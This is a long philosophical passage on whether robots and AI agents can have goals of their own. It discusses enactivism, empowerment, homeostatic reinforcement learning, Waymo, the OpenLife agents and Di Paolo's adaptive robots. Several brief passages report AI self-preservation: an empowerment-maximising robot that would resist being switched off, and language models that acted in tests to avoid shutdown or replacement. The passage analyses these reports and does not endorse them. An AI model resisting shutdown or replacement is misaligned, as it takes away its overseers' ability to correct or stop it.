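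The theory also suggested how purposeful movement goes wrong. When a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects swings back and forth around its target in the same way. Rosenblueth and his colleagues therefore proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

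But Rosenblueth and colleagues used "intrinsic" in a different sense from Froese and Ziemke. They meant that steering towards a goal is part of how the torpedo works, but not part of how a gun works. Froese and Ziemke mean that the goal belongs to the machine. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds that the cyberneticists took over an ambiguity about intrinsic and extrinsic purpose from behaviourist psychology. Their method could not have cleared it up, because it compares what goes into an object with what comes out and deliberately ignores its internal organisation. Rosenblueth and colleagues granted that organisms and machines differ deeply inside, but they listed only differences in materials, energy and speed, and did not mention that organisms make their own parts.

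Jonas used the same torpedo to argue against them. In the passages that Froese and Ziemke quote, he asks whether the torpedo is a "whole" that could have a purpose. He thinks it is not if it consists only of coupled sensing and movement. An animal also has a centre of concern between the two, because it has something to lose. A torpedo that misses its ship and sinks does not serve the navy's purpose, but it is no worse off than one that hits and explodes.

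Froese and Ziemke agree with the cyberneticists that purposeful behaviour requires some form of feedback, and deny only that feedback is enough. An engineer might reasonably try to build whatever else is needed.

### Hunger as an input

The psychologist Domenico Parisi described a robot that lives among scattered food and water. Its sensors detect the nearest food and the nearest water at the same time, so it needs a way to choose between them. Parisi added units to its neural network whose activity stands for hunger or thirst. The robot goes to the food when these units signal hunger and to the water when they signal thirst.

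Froese and Ziemke accept that these units help to produce the behaviour, but they consider it metaphorical at best, and misleading at worst, to say the robot wants a drink. If the programmer had called the two states "red" and "blue", and the food and water "red tokens" and "blue tokens", the robot would move exactly as before, but nobody would be tempted to call it thirsty.

Froese and Ziemke make the same objection to the "value systems" that roboticists give to learning robots. A value system rates what the robot has just done as good or bad. If it sends a positive signal whenever the gripper closes on an object, for example, the robot will learn to grasp things. Froese and Ziemke reply that this only makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated. They draw on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that programmers cannot make a meaningless fact matter to a computer by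 adding a second fact about its relevance, because the second fact is just as meaningless. A number labelled "value" seems to them to be another such fact.

The problem with this renaming argument is that it also applies to mice. Neuroscientists can make a well-fed mouse eat by stimulating a small group of cells in its hypothalamus, and the mouse would still eat if the cells were called "red cells". We are right to call them hunger cells because they normally become active when the mouse is short of energy, they make it eat, and eating ends the shortage. If an engineer connected Parisi's hunger unit to a real battery, the unit would also track a real shortage and help to end it, so "hunger" would be more than a label.

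The critics would have to say that a low battery is not a need, because a robot without charge merely stops, whereas a mouse without food dies. This objection is reasonable, but it concerns the robot's body and would apply however the robot came to have its low-battery signal.

### The robot on the table

Bourgine and Stewart describe a robot that must keep moving without falling off a table. The danger of falling exists whatever anyone calls it. Froese and Ziemke added a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table, which mattered only to the experimenter.

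Froese and Ziemke say that building that rule into the robot would change nothing. They seem to be right, so doing it would probably not rescue Bourgine and Stewart's definition of cognition. An engineer could paint a line down the middle, fit a camera, and program the robot to turn back whenever it sees the line. The robot would avoid the line as reliably as it avoids the edge, but the engineer could reprogram it overnight to stay on the other side, and it would be no worse off.

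This suggests testing a goal by reversing it and seeing what happens to the system. A thermostat with a reversed switch heats a warm room and leaves a cold one alone, which is bad only for the people inside. The table robot can swap sides without harm, but if it drives towards the edge instead of away from it, it breaks. A bacterium that swims away from its food is likely to starve. The test distinguishes goals that a system's existence depends on from goals that could be reversed without threatening it, but it does not show that anything matters *to* the bacterium.

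Froese and Ziemke also criticize Bourgine and Stewart's definition of an action as any interaction that affects the surroundings or changes the system's relation to them. Every interaction does that at some level of description. If somebody tilts a table and the robot on it slides, the robot's relation to the table changes, and we cannot tell from the definition whether the robot or the table acted. Froese and Ziemke follow Di Paolo in reserving "behaviour" for when a system regulates its interactions with its surroundings instead of merely undergoing them. They add that the regulation must belong to the system itself, and they think this is only possible if the system produces itself.

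The first half of this argument is convincing, but the second is less so, because we can tell whether a robot on a tilting table is braking or sliding by checking what its motors are doing. We do have to separate the robot from the table first, but its casing is a good enough boundary for that, even though a factory put it there.

### Rewards for staying near a set point

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. Usually the designer ties the reward to a task, such as winning a game. In *homeostatic* reinforcement learning, which the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed in the 2010s, the reward depends on the learner's internal state. The designer chooses a set point for each internal variable, and the reward for an action is the resulting reduction in distance from the set point:

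reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 80 per cent. Charging it from 50 to 60 per cent reduces its distance to the set point from 30 points to 20, so the reward is 10. If the designer squares the distances, the same ten points of charge earn a larger reward when the battery is low.

| Change in charge | Reward with plain distance | Reward with squared distance |
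|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 per cent | 30 − 20 = 10 | 900 − 400 = 500 |
| 70 to 80 per cent | 10 − 0 = 10 | 100 − 0 = 100 |
| 80 to 90 per cent | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 − 100 = −100 |

The last column resembles appetite. Food is most rewarding to a starving animal, less rewarding to one that is nearly full, and unpleasant to one that is full. The formula also removes the incentive to drain the battery on purpose. A robot that received a fixed reward for every charge could increase its total reward that way. Here, draining the battery from 80 to 50 per cent subtracts exactly as much reward as recharging it adds.

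This improves on Parisi's labels because what counts as good for the robot now varies with its condition. But the set point is 80 only because someone chose that number. If they had chosen 30, the robot would learn to stay away from its dock, and a full battery would count as a bad outcome.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes a more elaborate design based on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as its heartbeat or hunger. In the proposed machines, variables such as energy, heat and strain on the motors each have a preferred range, and the program subtracts a penalty from the task reward when a variable leaves its range. A second mechanism predicts threats to these variables and makes the machine more cautious before anything goes wrong. A third makes the machine explore partly to learn how its own internal states behave. Candia-Rivera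 distinguishes this design from ordinary monitoring, in which a machine records its temperature but the record doesn't affect what it does.

Candia-Rivera suggests that subtracting the penalty may stop success at a task from compensating for internal breakdown. The subtraction can't guarantee this by itself. If the penalty is 60 and the task pays 100, the machine still comes out ahead by damaging itself. The full design does add a layer that is meant to put stability first. But people still choose the variables, the ranges and the size of the penalties, and Candia-Rivera concedes that artificial systems have no "existential concern or lived significance". The framework offers working substitutes for these, and claims no more than that. (Some roboticists would go further and make robots physically vulnerable, so that leaving the range does real damage.)

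### Keeping options open

In a homeostatic design, somebody has to decide which internal states are good. *Empowerment*, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids this by assigning value to any situation in which the robot's actions can change what it senses.

The definition comes from information theory, which treats communication as sending messages through a channel that may be noisy. Here the robot's actions are the messages and its later sensor readings are what arrives at the other end. The mutual information between the two is the amount that the readings reveal about which action the robot took. It depends on how often the robot takes each action, and empowerment is the highest value it can reach under any such choice. This maximum is the *channel capacity* from actions to later sensor states:

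E(s) = max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

Here s is the present situation, A the action, S′ the next sensor state, and p(a) the probability of each action. Without noise, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the robot can tell apart.

A robot that can sense its position and move north, south, east or west has an empowerment of 2 bits on an open floor, because its four moves have four different outcomes. In a dead end, three of the moves hit walls and leave it where it was, so there are only two outcomes and its empowerment is 1 bit. With its power off, it has 0 bits. It also has 0 bits if its wheels work but its sensors have failed, because it can't detect any difference it makes.

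Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment could give a robot the kind of intrinsic value Froese and Ziemke demand. The measure requires no task, no list of good states, and no interpretation of what the sensors mean. A robot can calculate it from how its actions affect its sensors, whatever kind of body it has.

Guckelsberger and Salge also connect empowerment with self-production. A living system has to keep obtaining matter and energy, so it has to remain able to act and to sense the results. At zero empowerment it has lost this ability and cannot recover without help, so zero marks the limit of viability. A system that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves its ability to keep doing so. Guckelsberger and Salge compare this circle with Maturana and Varela's description of a living system as one that keeps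 its own organisation constant, and they conclude that a system that maintains its empowerment is organisationally closed.

Empowerment also distinguishes better from worse before any harm occurs. On a narrow bridge in a high wind, a robot near the edge is more likely to be blown off and lose its ability to act, so it has a reason to move towards the middle. One drawback, Guckelsberger and Salge point out, is that such a robot would try to stop people from switching it off.

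The argument for organisational closure fails because preserving an ability is different from producing the parts that have it. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoided dead ends would preserve its options without producing any of its own parts. Zero empowerment is also not always irreversible. A robot with a timer can shut down for the night, have no options while it is off, and restart itself in the morning.

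Guckelsberger and Salge concede that maximising empowerment cannot create a precarious existence, but claim that it would express genuine concern in a system that already had one. Froese and Ziemke's main requirement therefore still stands. The designer has also still chosen to count having options as good, even though the designer no longer chooses which states are good. Adding one minus sign to the program would make the same robot seek out dead ends, or its own off switch, and this would harm it no more than being put in storage.

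In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) reach a similar verdict on reinforcement learning as a whole. Their view carries some weight because Sutton is one of the founders of the field. They ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. A thermostat or other controller can measure how far it is from its target at each moment. Reinforcement learning goes further because it evaluates actions by their delayed effects, but the reward function still comes from outside. They regard learning from curiosity and similar internal signals as progress, yet hold that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". They also leave open whether an artificial system that maintains itself would have to maintain its battery, its hardware, or perhaps what it has learned.

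### Evolution set our values too

All these criticisms of robots seem to apply to animals and people as well. No animal or person chose to need food or to feel pain. Natural selection shaped those responses over millions of years, so if a goal from outside cannot be one's own, they have no goals of their own either. The biologist Ernst Mayr came close to treating organisms and machines alike. As Nahas recounts, Mayr held in 1974 that organisms are goal-directed because of a genetic program that natural selection produced and the growing organism carries out. The objection applies especially to Froese and Ziemke, because they count a limit as external even when an evolutionary algorithm, rather than an engineer, produced it.

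One reply is that natural selection is not a person. An engineer wants the floor clean, so the cleaning robot's goal already belongs to someone, whereas nobody wanted *E. coli* to find sugar. This is true, but it doesn't show that the goal belongs to the bacterium, since it might belong to nobody. A goal can also have more than one owner, since people bred sheepdogs to herd and yet the urge to herd is also the dog's own.

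Froese and Ziemke's own theory suggests a better reply, because its criterion is a system's present organisation, not its origin. Evolution explains how *E. coli* came to have its metabolism, but the bacterium needs energy today because its metabolism would otherwise stop. Nothing the robot is now doing makes 80 per cent the right level of charge. This reply separates hunger from a thermostat setting.

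But it succeeds only by giving up the original complaint. If present organisation is what matters, a cell that chemists had designed in full could have needs of its own, and a robot that had assembled itself by accident could lack them. So we can't deny that a machine has a goal just because somebody programmed it.

The reply also fits some goals much better than others. A Pacific salmon, like the torpedo, does not survive achieving its goal. It stops eating when it returns to its river, swims upstream, spawns, and soon dies. Reversing its goal would help it survive, since when biologists castrated kokanee salmon before maturity, the fish lived up to twice as long as usual. If a goal were an animal's own only when the animal's survival depended on it, spawning would not be the salmon's own goal.

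An enactive theorist can answer that the salmon's other goals belong to it because it is a living individual that can have goals. That seems sensible, and it would also cover a mathematician's wish to prove a theorem. But it means that a goal can be a system's own without coming from the limits of the system's existence, as long as the system can own goals at all. On the same condition, a set point that an engineer typed in could be a robot's own. Jonas asked whether the torpedo meets that condition, and we can't answer the same question about a robot by finding out who wrote its program.

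## Driverless cars, general-purpose robots and software agents in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses software that learned much of its driving from examples rather than from a rule for every cyclist, puddle or double-parked van it might meet. It is much harder to point to where somebody put the goal in a Waymo car than in a thermostat, which has a dial for it. Many people now have such cars in mind when they call a machine autonomous.

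### A taxi and a household robot

The passenger of a driverless car chooses the destination in an app. The car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Neural networks identify other road users and predict where each will go. The software then plans a path for the next few seconds and turns it into steering and braking, repeating this many times a second. The networks do not learn during the ride. Waymo retrains them centrally and sends the new version to the whole fleet. Staff at depots charge, clean and repair the cars, and if a passenger leaves a door open on one of Waymo's Jaguars, somebody has to come and shut it.

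People can give a general-purpose robot a goal in words. *π0.5* (2025), from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence, describes a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms. When told to clean the kitchen, it first produces a smaller task in words, such as picking up a plate, and then computes about a second of movement towards it before processing new camera images. Its training data included pictures and text from the web, recordings from other robots, and about 400 hours of similar robots doing chores in about 100 homes. After training, it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, although it sometimes repeatedly opened and shut the same drawer while putting things away. The network's connections stay fixed while the robot works.

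| Question | Waymo car | Robot running π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes and replaces its parts? | Factories make them and mechanics replace them | Factories make them and the owner's staff replace them |
| Does it still exist as the same thing when it stops? | Yes | Yes |
| Where does its standard of success come from? | The passenger picks the destination; Waymo and traffic law settle what counts as driving well | The user gives the instruction; human demonstrations showed what counts as tidy |
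| Does it regulate itself against limits set by its own organisation? | It goes to a depot when its charge runs low, at a level Waymo chose | Hardly, since the model receives no reading of its battery |

These answers match the vacuum cleaner's except in the third row. Nobody gave π0.5 a definition of a tidy kitchen, and the robot decides whether to deal with the plate or the sponge first. But a robot trained to empty the cupboards onto the floor would also do that if the user asked, and would be no worse off. The robot produces its own smaller goals, in the sense that no person chose them, but they all serve an instruction that could be reversed without threatening the robot's existence.

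### What robots could not do in 2009

Froese and Ziemke argued from robots' poor performance as well as from their organisation. They cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had remarked that robots fell short of insects, and they took up an old difficulty in AI, that programs kept failing to tell which of the countless facts about a situation matter. The enactive explanation was that nothing matters to a system with nothing to lose, so the failures counted as evidence for the theory.

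City driving is a good test of whether a machine can tell what is relevant, because a driver has to treat a ball rolling into the road very differently from a plastic bag. Waymo compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026, with human driving in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes that injured anyone, a reduction of 82 per cent.

These are the company's figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar result. It found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The comparison somewhat favours the cars because, as Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The cars also kept to slower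 streets, and half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

Waymo has described its human benchmark as one for surface streets, and some of its cars' worst mistakes have happened on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere.

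The cars had made the same kind of mistake in May, and Waymo had recalled the fleet and changed the software. According to the recall filing, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If the second explanation is right, the cars detected what was in front of them but gave it the wrong weight, which is almost exactly the old difficulty. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says something similar in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He says an automated car can identify everything on the roadway and still often fail to understand context.

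Living things make similar mistakes, so it would be wrong to blame the cars' failures on their lack of a metabolism. Newly hatched sea turtles find the sea by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, so on beaches with street lamps many crawl inland and die. They produce themselves and their survival is at stake, yet they still misjudge what matters when their surroundings change. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, which is why road crews park trucks with crash cushions behind the area where they are working.

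The change has been faster outside driving. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player must work out the goal and which features of the screen matter. When ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, it reported that people could solve every game and that the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November the best models scored far higher.

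If machines couldn't tell what matters because they lacked a metabolism, machines without one should have kept failing. They have improved enormously, so the explanation was either wrong or very incomplete. An ant is still better than these robots at keeping itself fed, but that is a difference in self-maintenance, and the theory was supposed to show that self-maintenance explains other differences.

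None of this refutes Froese and Ziemke's conclusion, which allows a machine any amount of skill without a purpose of its own. But it weakens their case, because their theory of metabolism and meaning would have been more convincing if it had also explained why robots kept failing. Their remaining claim is about organisation and rests on Kant's and Jonas's arguments, so driving records can't be evidence for or against it.

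### Jaeger on imitated agency

Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, still defends both parts of the older argument. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that artificial agents only imitate agency and that calling them agents is a misnomer. He bases this on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

The most familiar argument against robot autonomy is based on self-production. A cell's main goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal. Jaeger writes that an algorithm acts on behalf of some person or organisation "or it does not act at all", and gives self-driving cars as an example. He adds that one can store, erase and reload an algorithm any number of times without affecting how well it works.

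Jaeger's next difference is embodiment. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can so that the same computer can run any program, but a cell has no such separation. Its DNA specifies the enzymes that read the DNA, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape in a chemical environment that the whole cell maintains. The cell's "program" therefore helps build the machinery that runs it, whereas Waymo's driving software does not make its own chips or cameras. Jaeger argues that putting an algorithm into a robot does not change this, because people still have to supply the sensors and motors that connect the algorithm with the world.

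Jaeger also distinguishes large worlds from small ones, terms he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world all possible problems are well defined, as in chess. In a large world information is scarce and often misleading, and an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. He argues that algorithms are confined to small worlds however much data they have, because everything they can deal with is already in their code, their data and the computer they run on.

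This last claim is hard to reconcile with how a driverless taxi works. A child standing behind a parked van is hidden from the car as well as from a human driver, and the software has to allow for children it cannot detect. Jaeger could reply that the car's world contains only sensor readings, all of which it has, but in that sense a mouse's world contains only nerve signals, all of which it has too. He can answer that the mouse made its own eyes and nerves, whereas the car's sensors came from a supplier. That difference is real, but it is a difference in self-production, so for robots the arguments from embodiment and from large worlds add little to the argument from self-production.

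Jaeger also predicted that algorithms can manage only three of the seven abilities that he said make up general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving and learning. The other four are common sense, handling ambiguity, forming new representations of what one knows, and setting one's own goals. He allowed that algorithms could beat us at long mathematical proofs, so AI's recent successes in mathematics do not contradict his prediction. On ambiguity, he wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings, but today's language models explain puns and make them up.

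He can say that they merely imitate an understanding of puns, but then calling it imitation no longer gives us a reason to expect them to fail at anything. The word also fits some activities badly. A Waymo car is really driving, not imitating it, because its passengers get where they are going. It might imitate having a stake in the journey, but we can't tell from its driving skill whether it has one.

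### Can a computer judge what matters?

Jaeger developed the point about large worlds with four co-authors. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that picking out what is relevant cannot be wholly a matter of computation. Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. Nobody could list in advance all the features of the world that might matter to an organism.
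2. An algorithm works only within a frame, meaning a defined set of variables, actions and goals, and somebody has to supply the frame from outside.
3. If another algorithm chose the frame, it would need a frame of its own, and so on without end.
4. Organisms, including bacteria, do pick out what matters.

They conclude that organisms must be doing something more than computing. They allow that a program can approximate what organisms do, but claim that it always leaves something out. They compare this with Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

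The premise about lists is surely right, since no engineer could write down everything that might turn up on a road. But it applies to every limited being. Turtle hatchlings, for example, are misled by street lamps, which their ancestors never encountered. The analogy with Gödel's theorem has the same limitation, because the theorem shows that a formal system misses something but not that a bacterium would detect it.

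The premise about frames is ambiguous. If a frame is a fixed set of inputs and outputs, π0.5 has one, since it can only receive images, words and joint positions and can only move its own arms and wheels. Organisms have frames of this sort too. *E. coli* has five kinds of receptor, and no single cell can develop a sixth when it encounters a new poison. If a frame is a list of the features that matter, however, the premise is false of trained networks. Nobody specified which patches of an image show the handle of a mug. π0.5 acquired whatever it uses to find handles through training, which adjusted its connections in response to its errors.

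This also suggests how the regress stops. Jaeger and colleagues attribute the bacterium's ability to tell food from poison to blind trial and error over countless generations. If that process can give a bacterium a workable sense of what matters, without anyone first solving the problem of relevance, it is unclear why training could not do the same for a network. They regard evolution as open-ended in a way that no algorithm is, because organisms keep creating possibilities that nobody could have listed. Even if they are right, it would not follow that a bacterium swimming up a gradient today is doing anything a program could not do.

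Their deeper reason is that relevance depends on goals. If nothing in a system's world is good or bad for it, they argue, then nothing there can be relevant to it, and only a self-producing system has goals of its own. On this reading, a Waymo car that brakes for a child judges what is relevant to its passengers, the child and Waymo, but nothing is relevant to the car itself. This is consistent, but it assumes that machines have no purposes of their own, so it can't be independent evidence for that claim.

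### Agents that have to pay for themselves

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach to the question in *OpenLife*, where they tried to build agents whose own continuation is at stake. Each agent runs on a large language model that keeps no memory between calls. Other processes around the model store memories, detect messages and suggest actions. The agent also writes files about who it is and how it should behave, and the system gives these to the model every time it runs. Each call uses part of a budget, and the researchers treat an empty budget as death.

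Researchers ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents could post, write code, publish and take payment, and nobody assigned them tasks. At first one agent woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget waking up and going back to sleep, until the researchers lengthened the interval. Later the agents could set their own intervals.

The agents started with a balance of $600, but none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In June one agent, which had named itself sami, sold a stranger a short book of its essays for $5, a third of the daily allowance.

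At first the agents mostly answered messages, but by the end most of their posts on the shared chat server were not replies. Their activity rose steeply after late April, when the researchers deleted a default instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents instead that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate what emerged on its own from the effect of telling the agents what they were.

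One of their observations supports Jaeger. A language model that competently solves problems people give it was much weaker at finding the problems it had to solve to keep itself running. Jaeger thought algorithms would never have this ability to set goals. But there are other explanations. Developers train these models mainly to carry out requests, and it is hard for a program to make money on the internet because websites require phone numbers and proof that the visitor is human. A clever person without identity documents or a bank account might not have done much better in twelve weeks.

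The limits come closer to being the agents' own than the threshold does to being the vacuum cleaner's. An agent that reversed its policy and spent as fast as it could would stop sooner, so thrift passes the reversal test that a thermostat's setting fails. The agents also responded to shortage before the money was gone, by saving, waiting and changing strategy, which looks like adaptivity. They also remake a small part of themselves when they rewrite the files that shape their next waking.

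But nothing about the agent's organisation makes running out of money fatal. A starved bacterium falls apart, whereas an OpenLife agent with no money left still has its files on the disk, and the language model goes on serving other customers. Anyone who tops up the account can restart the agent, just as someone can recharge Froese and Ziemke's stranded robot. One of the six agents ran on a local model, so no outside supplier charged for each call and its budget was even more a matter of bookkeeping. Masumori and colleagues state that they claim neither closure nor autopoiesis, and that the agents depend on an external budget.

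Some language models have acted in tests to avoid being switched off or replaced. Masumori and colleagues suggest that such models may already have a latent disposition towards self-maintenance. The behaviour alone doesn't settle whether staying on is the model's own goal or someone else's. A model can't finish an assigned task once it is off, so staying on may serve the person who assigned the task. The model has also learned from human writing, in which many characters try to stay alive. Neither explanation proves that the goal isn't the model's own, since a goal's origin doesn't determine who has it. But we still need a reason to think that being switched off is bad for the model. On the organisational view, resistance can't provide one, because switching the model off leaves its file of connection strengths unchanged.

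### The claim that AI is alive

All this assumes that being alive means producing oneself. The biologist William Haseltine rejects that standard. In *A New Form Of Life* (2026) he defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment, and concludes that AI systems already meet the definition. He compares them to viruses. A viral genome does nothing by itself, but inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to make copies. Some copies differ, and the fitter ones persist. AI systems also vary and undergo selection, and Haseltine sees data centres as the environment they need.

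Haseltine expects the objection that nothing can be alive if it depends on hardware and electricity that people provide. He replies that everything alive depends on something, as viruses depend on cells and humans on an atmosphere and a food chain. This answers that objection, but cultivated maize is a better example than the virus, because it is undoubtedly alive even though it cannot scatter its own seeds and would die out without farmers.

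Froese and Ziemke, however, object that a robot does not use what it gets to make itself. They accept that it needs electricity, just as a bacterium needs sugar. Maize depends on farmers for sowing, but each plant builds its own roots and leaves, whereas a language model builds nothing comparable.

Haseltine's definition also describes populations, whereas a purpose has to belong to an individual. A mule wants its hay even though it cannot reproduce. Influenza viruses reproduce, vary and undergo selection, but few people would say that a single virus wants anything. So even if Haseltine is right that AI is alive, we could not infer that any particular model or robot has goals. Having his four properties could at most give it parts with functions, in the selection theory's sense.

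Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, attribute goals to individual systems and draw no sharp line between organisms and machines. They measure an agent by its "cognitive light cone", the extent in space and time of the largest goal it can pursue. The smallest goals are the set points of self-regulating systems. A bacterium's cone covers its immediate surroundings and a few minutes, while a person can work towards stable food prices in the next century. They point out that every human being starts as a single cell, and that embryology shows no moment when chemistry becomes a mind.

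The cone is useful for comparing what systems can do. A Waymo car, which plans routes across a whole city, would have a much wider cone than a bacterium. That is awkward if the cone is also meant to show what a system cares about, as Pezzulo and Levin suggest, because the car's route matters to the passenger whether or not it matters to the car. The embryo example doesn't help with machines either. An embryo develops gradually, but it is made of living cells at every stage, so it never crosses the line Jaeger wants to draw between living and nonliving systems.

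The astrobiologist Sara Walker goes further than Haseltine and holds in *AI Is Life* that technology is life. This could fit the organisational view if something larger than the machine produces itself. Waymo's engineers, depots, suppliers and cars together form a system that keeps replacing its own parts, partly with money from fares. If a taxi business is organisationally closed, as Varela thought some social systems were, a car has a function within it, as a pump has in a cell. Like the pump, though, the car would still have no purpose of its own.

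## A simulated robot that recovers from inverted vision

The connections in π0.5's network stay fixed while the robot works, so nothing inside it changes when it gets stuck opening and shutting a drawer. People do change when things keep going wrong. In 1962 the psychologist James Taylor described a subject who gradually adapted his behaviour to spectacles that distorted his visual field. Natural selection can't have prepared anybody for such spectacles, so Froese and Ziemke think the recovery probably comes from some general principle of how organisms work.

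Di Paolo (2000), in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions*, looked for a similar recovery in simulated robots. He evolved them to approach lights, swapped their left and right light sensors, and found that they could regain this ability. The principle he used came from 1940s cybernetics.

### Ultrastability

If someone rewires a thermostat so that it heats the room when the room is already too hot, it will go on heating, because it has only one way of responding to temperature. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a kind of system that could correct such a fault, which he called *ultrastable*. It has an ordinary feedback loop with its surroundings and a second loop that usually acts only when some important quantity leaves its limits. The second loop then keeps changing how the system is organised until the quantity returns.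 An ultrastable thermostat would start altering its own wiring when the room became too hot, and would stop when it hit on an arrangement that cooled the room.

The changes can be random, because the system doesn't need to identify what went wrong. It only has to keep changing until the trouble stops. In 1948 Ashby built a machine that worked this way, the homeostat, which had four connected units. When a unit's needle strayed too far, a switch moved to another setting from a random list, and this continued until all four needles settled.

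Ashby called the quantities that an animal has to keep within limits its *essential variables*. Some, like the level of oxygen in the blood, are lethal outside those limits. Others, like heat on the skin, only signal a threat. Taylor used Ashby's theory to explain how his subject adapted to the spectacles.

### The neurons and their bounds

Di Paolo took the firing rates of a robot's artificial neurons as its essential variables. Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, followed his method as closely as they could with a network of only three neurons, and their equations show how it works. The robot has a round body, two motors and two light sensors. Each neuron *i* obeys

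τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢzⱼ + Σₖ sₖᵢIₖ

zᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^−(yᵢ + bᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the neuron's internal state, and zᵢ is its firing rate, between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron *j*, Iₖ is the reading of light sensor *k*, and sₖᵢ is how strongly that sensor affects the neuron. The bias bᵢ shifts the firing rate up or down, and τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron reacts. Without input, the state drifts back to zero. Signals from the other neurons and the sensors raise or lower it.

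A neuron is within bounds if its state, corrected for the bias, lies between −2 and 2, which means a firing rate between about 0.12 and 0.88. As long as it stays there, its incoming connections do not change. Outside the bounds, they change by a rule such as

Δwⱼᵢ = δ · ηⱼᵢ · pᵢ · zⱼ · zᵢ

The factor pᵢ is zero inside the bounds and positive or negative outside them, ηⱼᵢ sets the speed and direction of change for that connection, and δ keeps the weight between −8 and 8. For example, with invented numbers, a neuron might fire at 0.95, which is too fast, while a neuron connected to it fires at 0.6. If η times p is −0.25 and δ is 1, the connection changes by −0.25 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about −0.14. The overactive neuron then receives a little less input from its neighbour. Two other rules compare one neuron's firing rate with a threshold, and a fourth leaves the connection unchanged.

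Under these rules, a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. The rules do not refer to the light, and neither neuron records whether the robot is heading the right way.

### Swapping the sensors

In Di Paolo's experiment, an evolutionary algorithm chose the rule and the speed of change for each connection, along with the network's other settings. It favoured robots that, over a long series of lights, approached each one as it appeared and kept their neurons within bounds. The robots had normal vision throughout this evolution.

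Di Paolo then swapped the wiring of the left and right sensors, and the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases their neurons went out of bounds, and the connections began to change. After what Di Paolo calls "long periods of maladaptation", the robots approached lights again. They also adapted when he drastically altered the strength of their sensors or motors. According to Froese and Ziemke, only some of the robots regained the behaviour. Di Paolo described the results as preliminary.

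Evolution selected networks whose neurons stayed within bounds while the robot approached lights. When its sensors are swapped, the robot steers away from the light, and its neurons receive unfamiliar input and leave their bounds. The connections then keep changing until the neurons return within bounds. If the neurons can stay there only when the robot is approaching lights, the robot regains its old behaviour as a by-product.

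Santos and colleagues followed the recovery in more detail by swapping the sensors every 250 seconds for 15,000 seconds. After the first swap, their robot turned in circles and hardly got any closer to the light. Its performance with swapped sensors then improved steadily over about 10,000 seconds, half of which it spent with normal vision. The neurons took longer to respond, and began to return within their bounds only after about 5,000 seconds. By the end, the robot could approach lights with its sensors either way round, and it switched between the two ways of steering without any neuron first leaving its bounds.

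These times are a poor guide to how long an unprepared robot needs. Santos and colleagues evolved their robots with swapped sensors, and even rewarded them for failing in the first half of a swapped-sensor trial and succeeding in the second. Di Paolo's result is more striking because neither his robots nor their ancestors had been exposed to swapped sensors before the test.

### Does the robot make sense of its trouble?

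The robot changed because of its own internal condition, and the change restored both that condition and the behaviour. No engineer repaired it, and it received no reward signal indicating that it was going the wrong way. This makes it much closer to an animal than a robot with a number labelled "hunger" is, and the process resembles the adaptivity that Di Paolo defined five years later.

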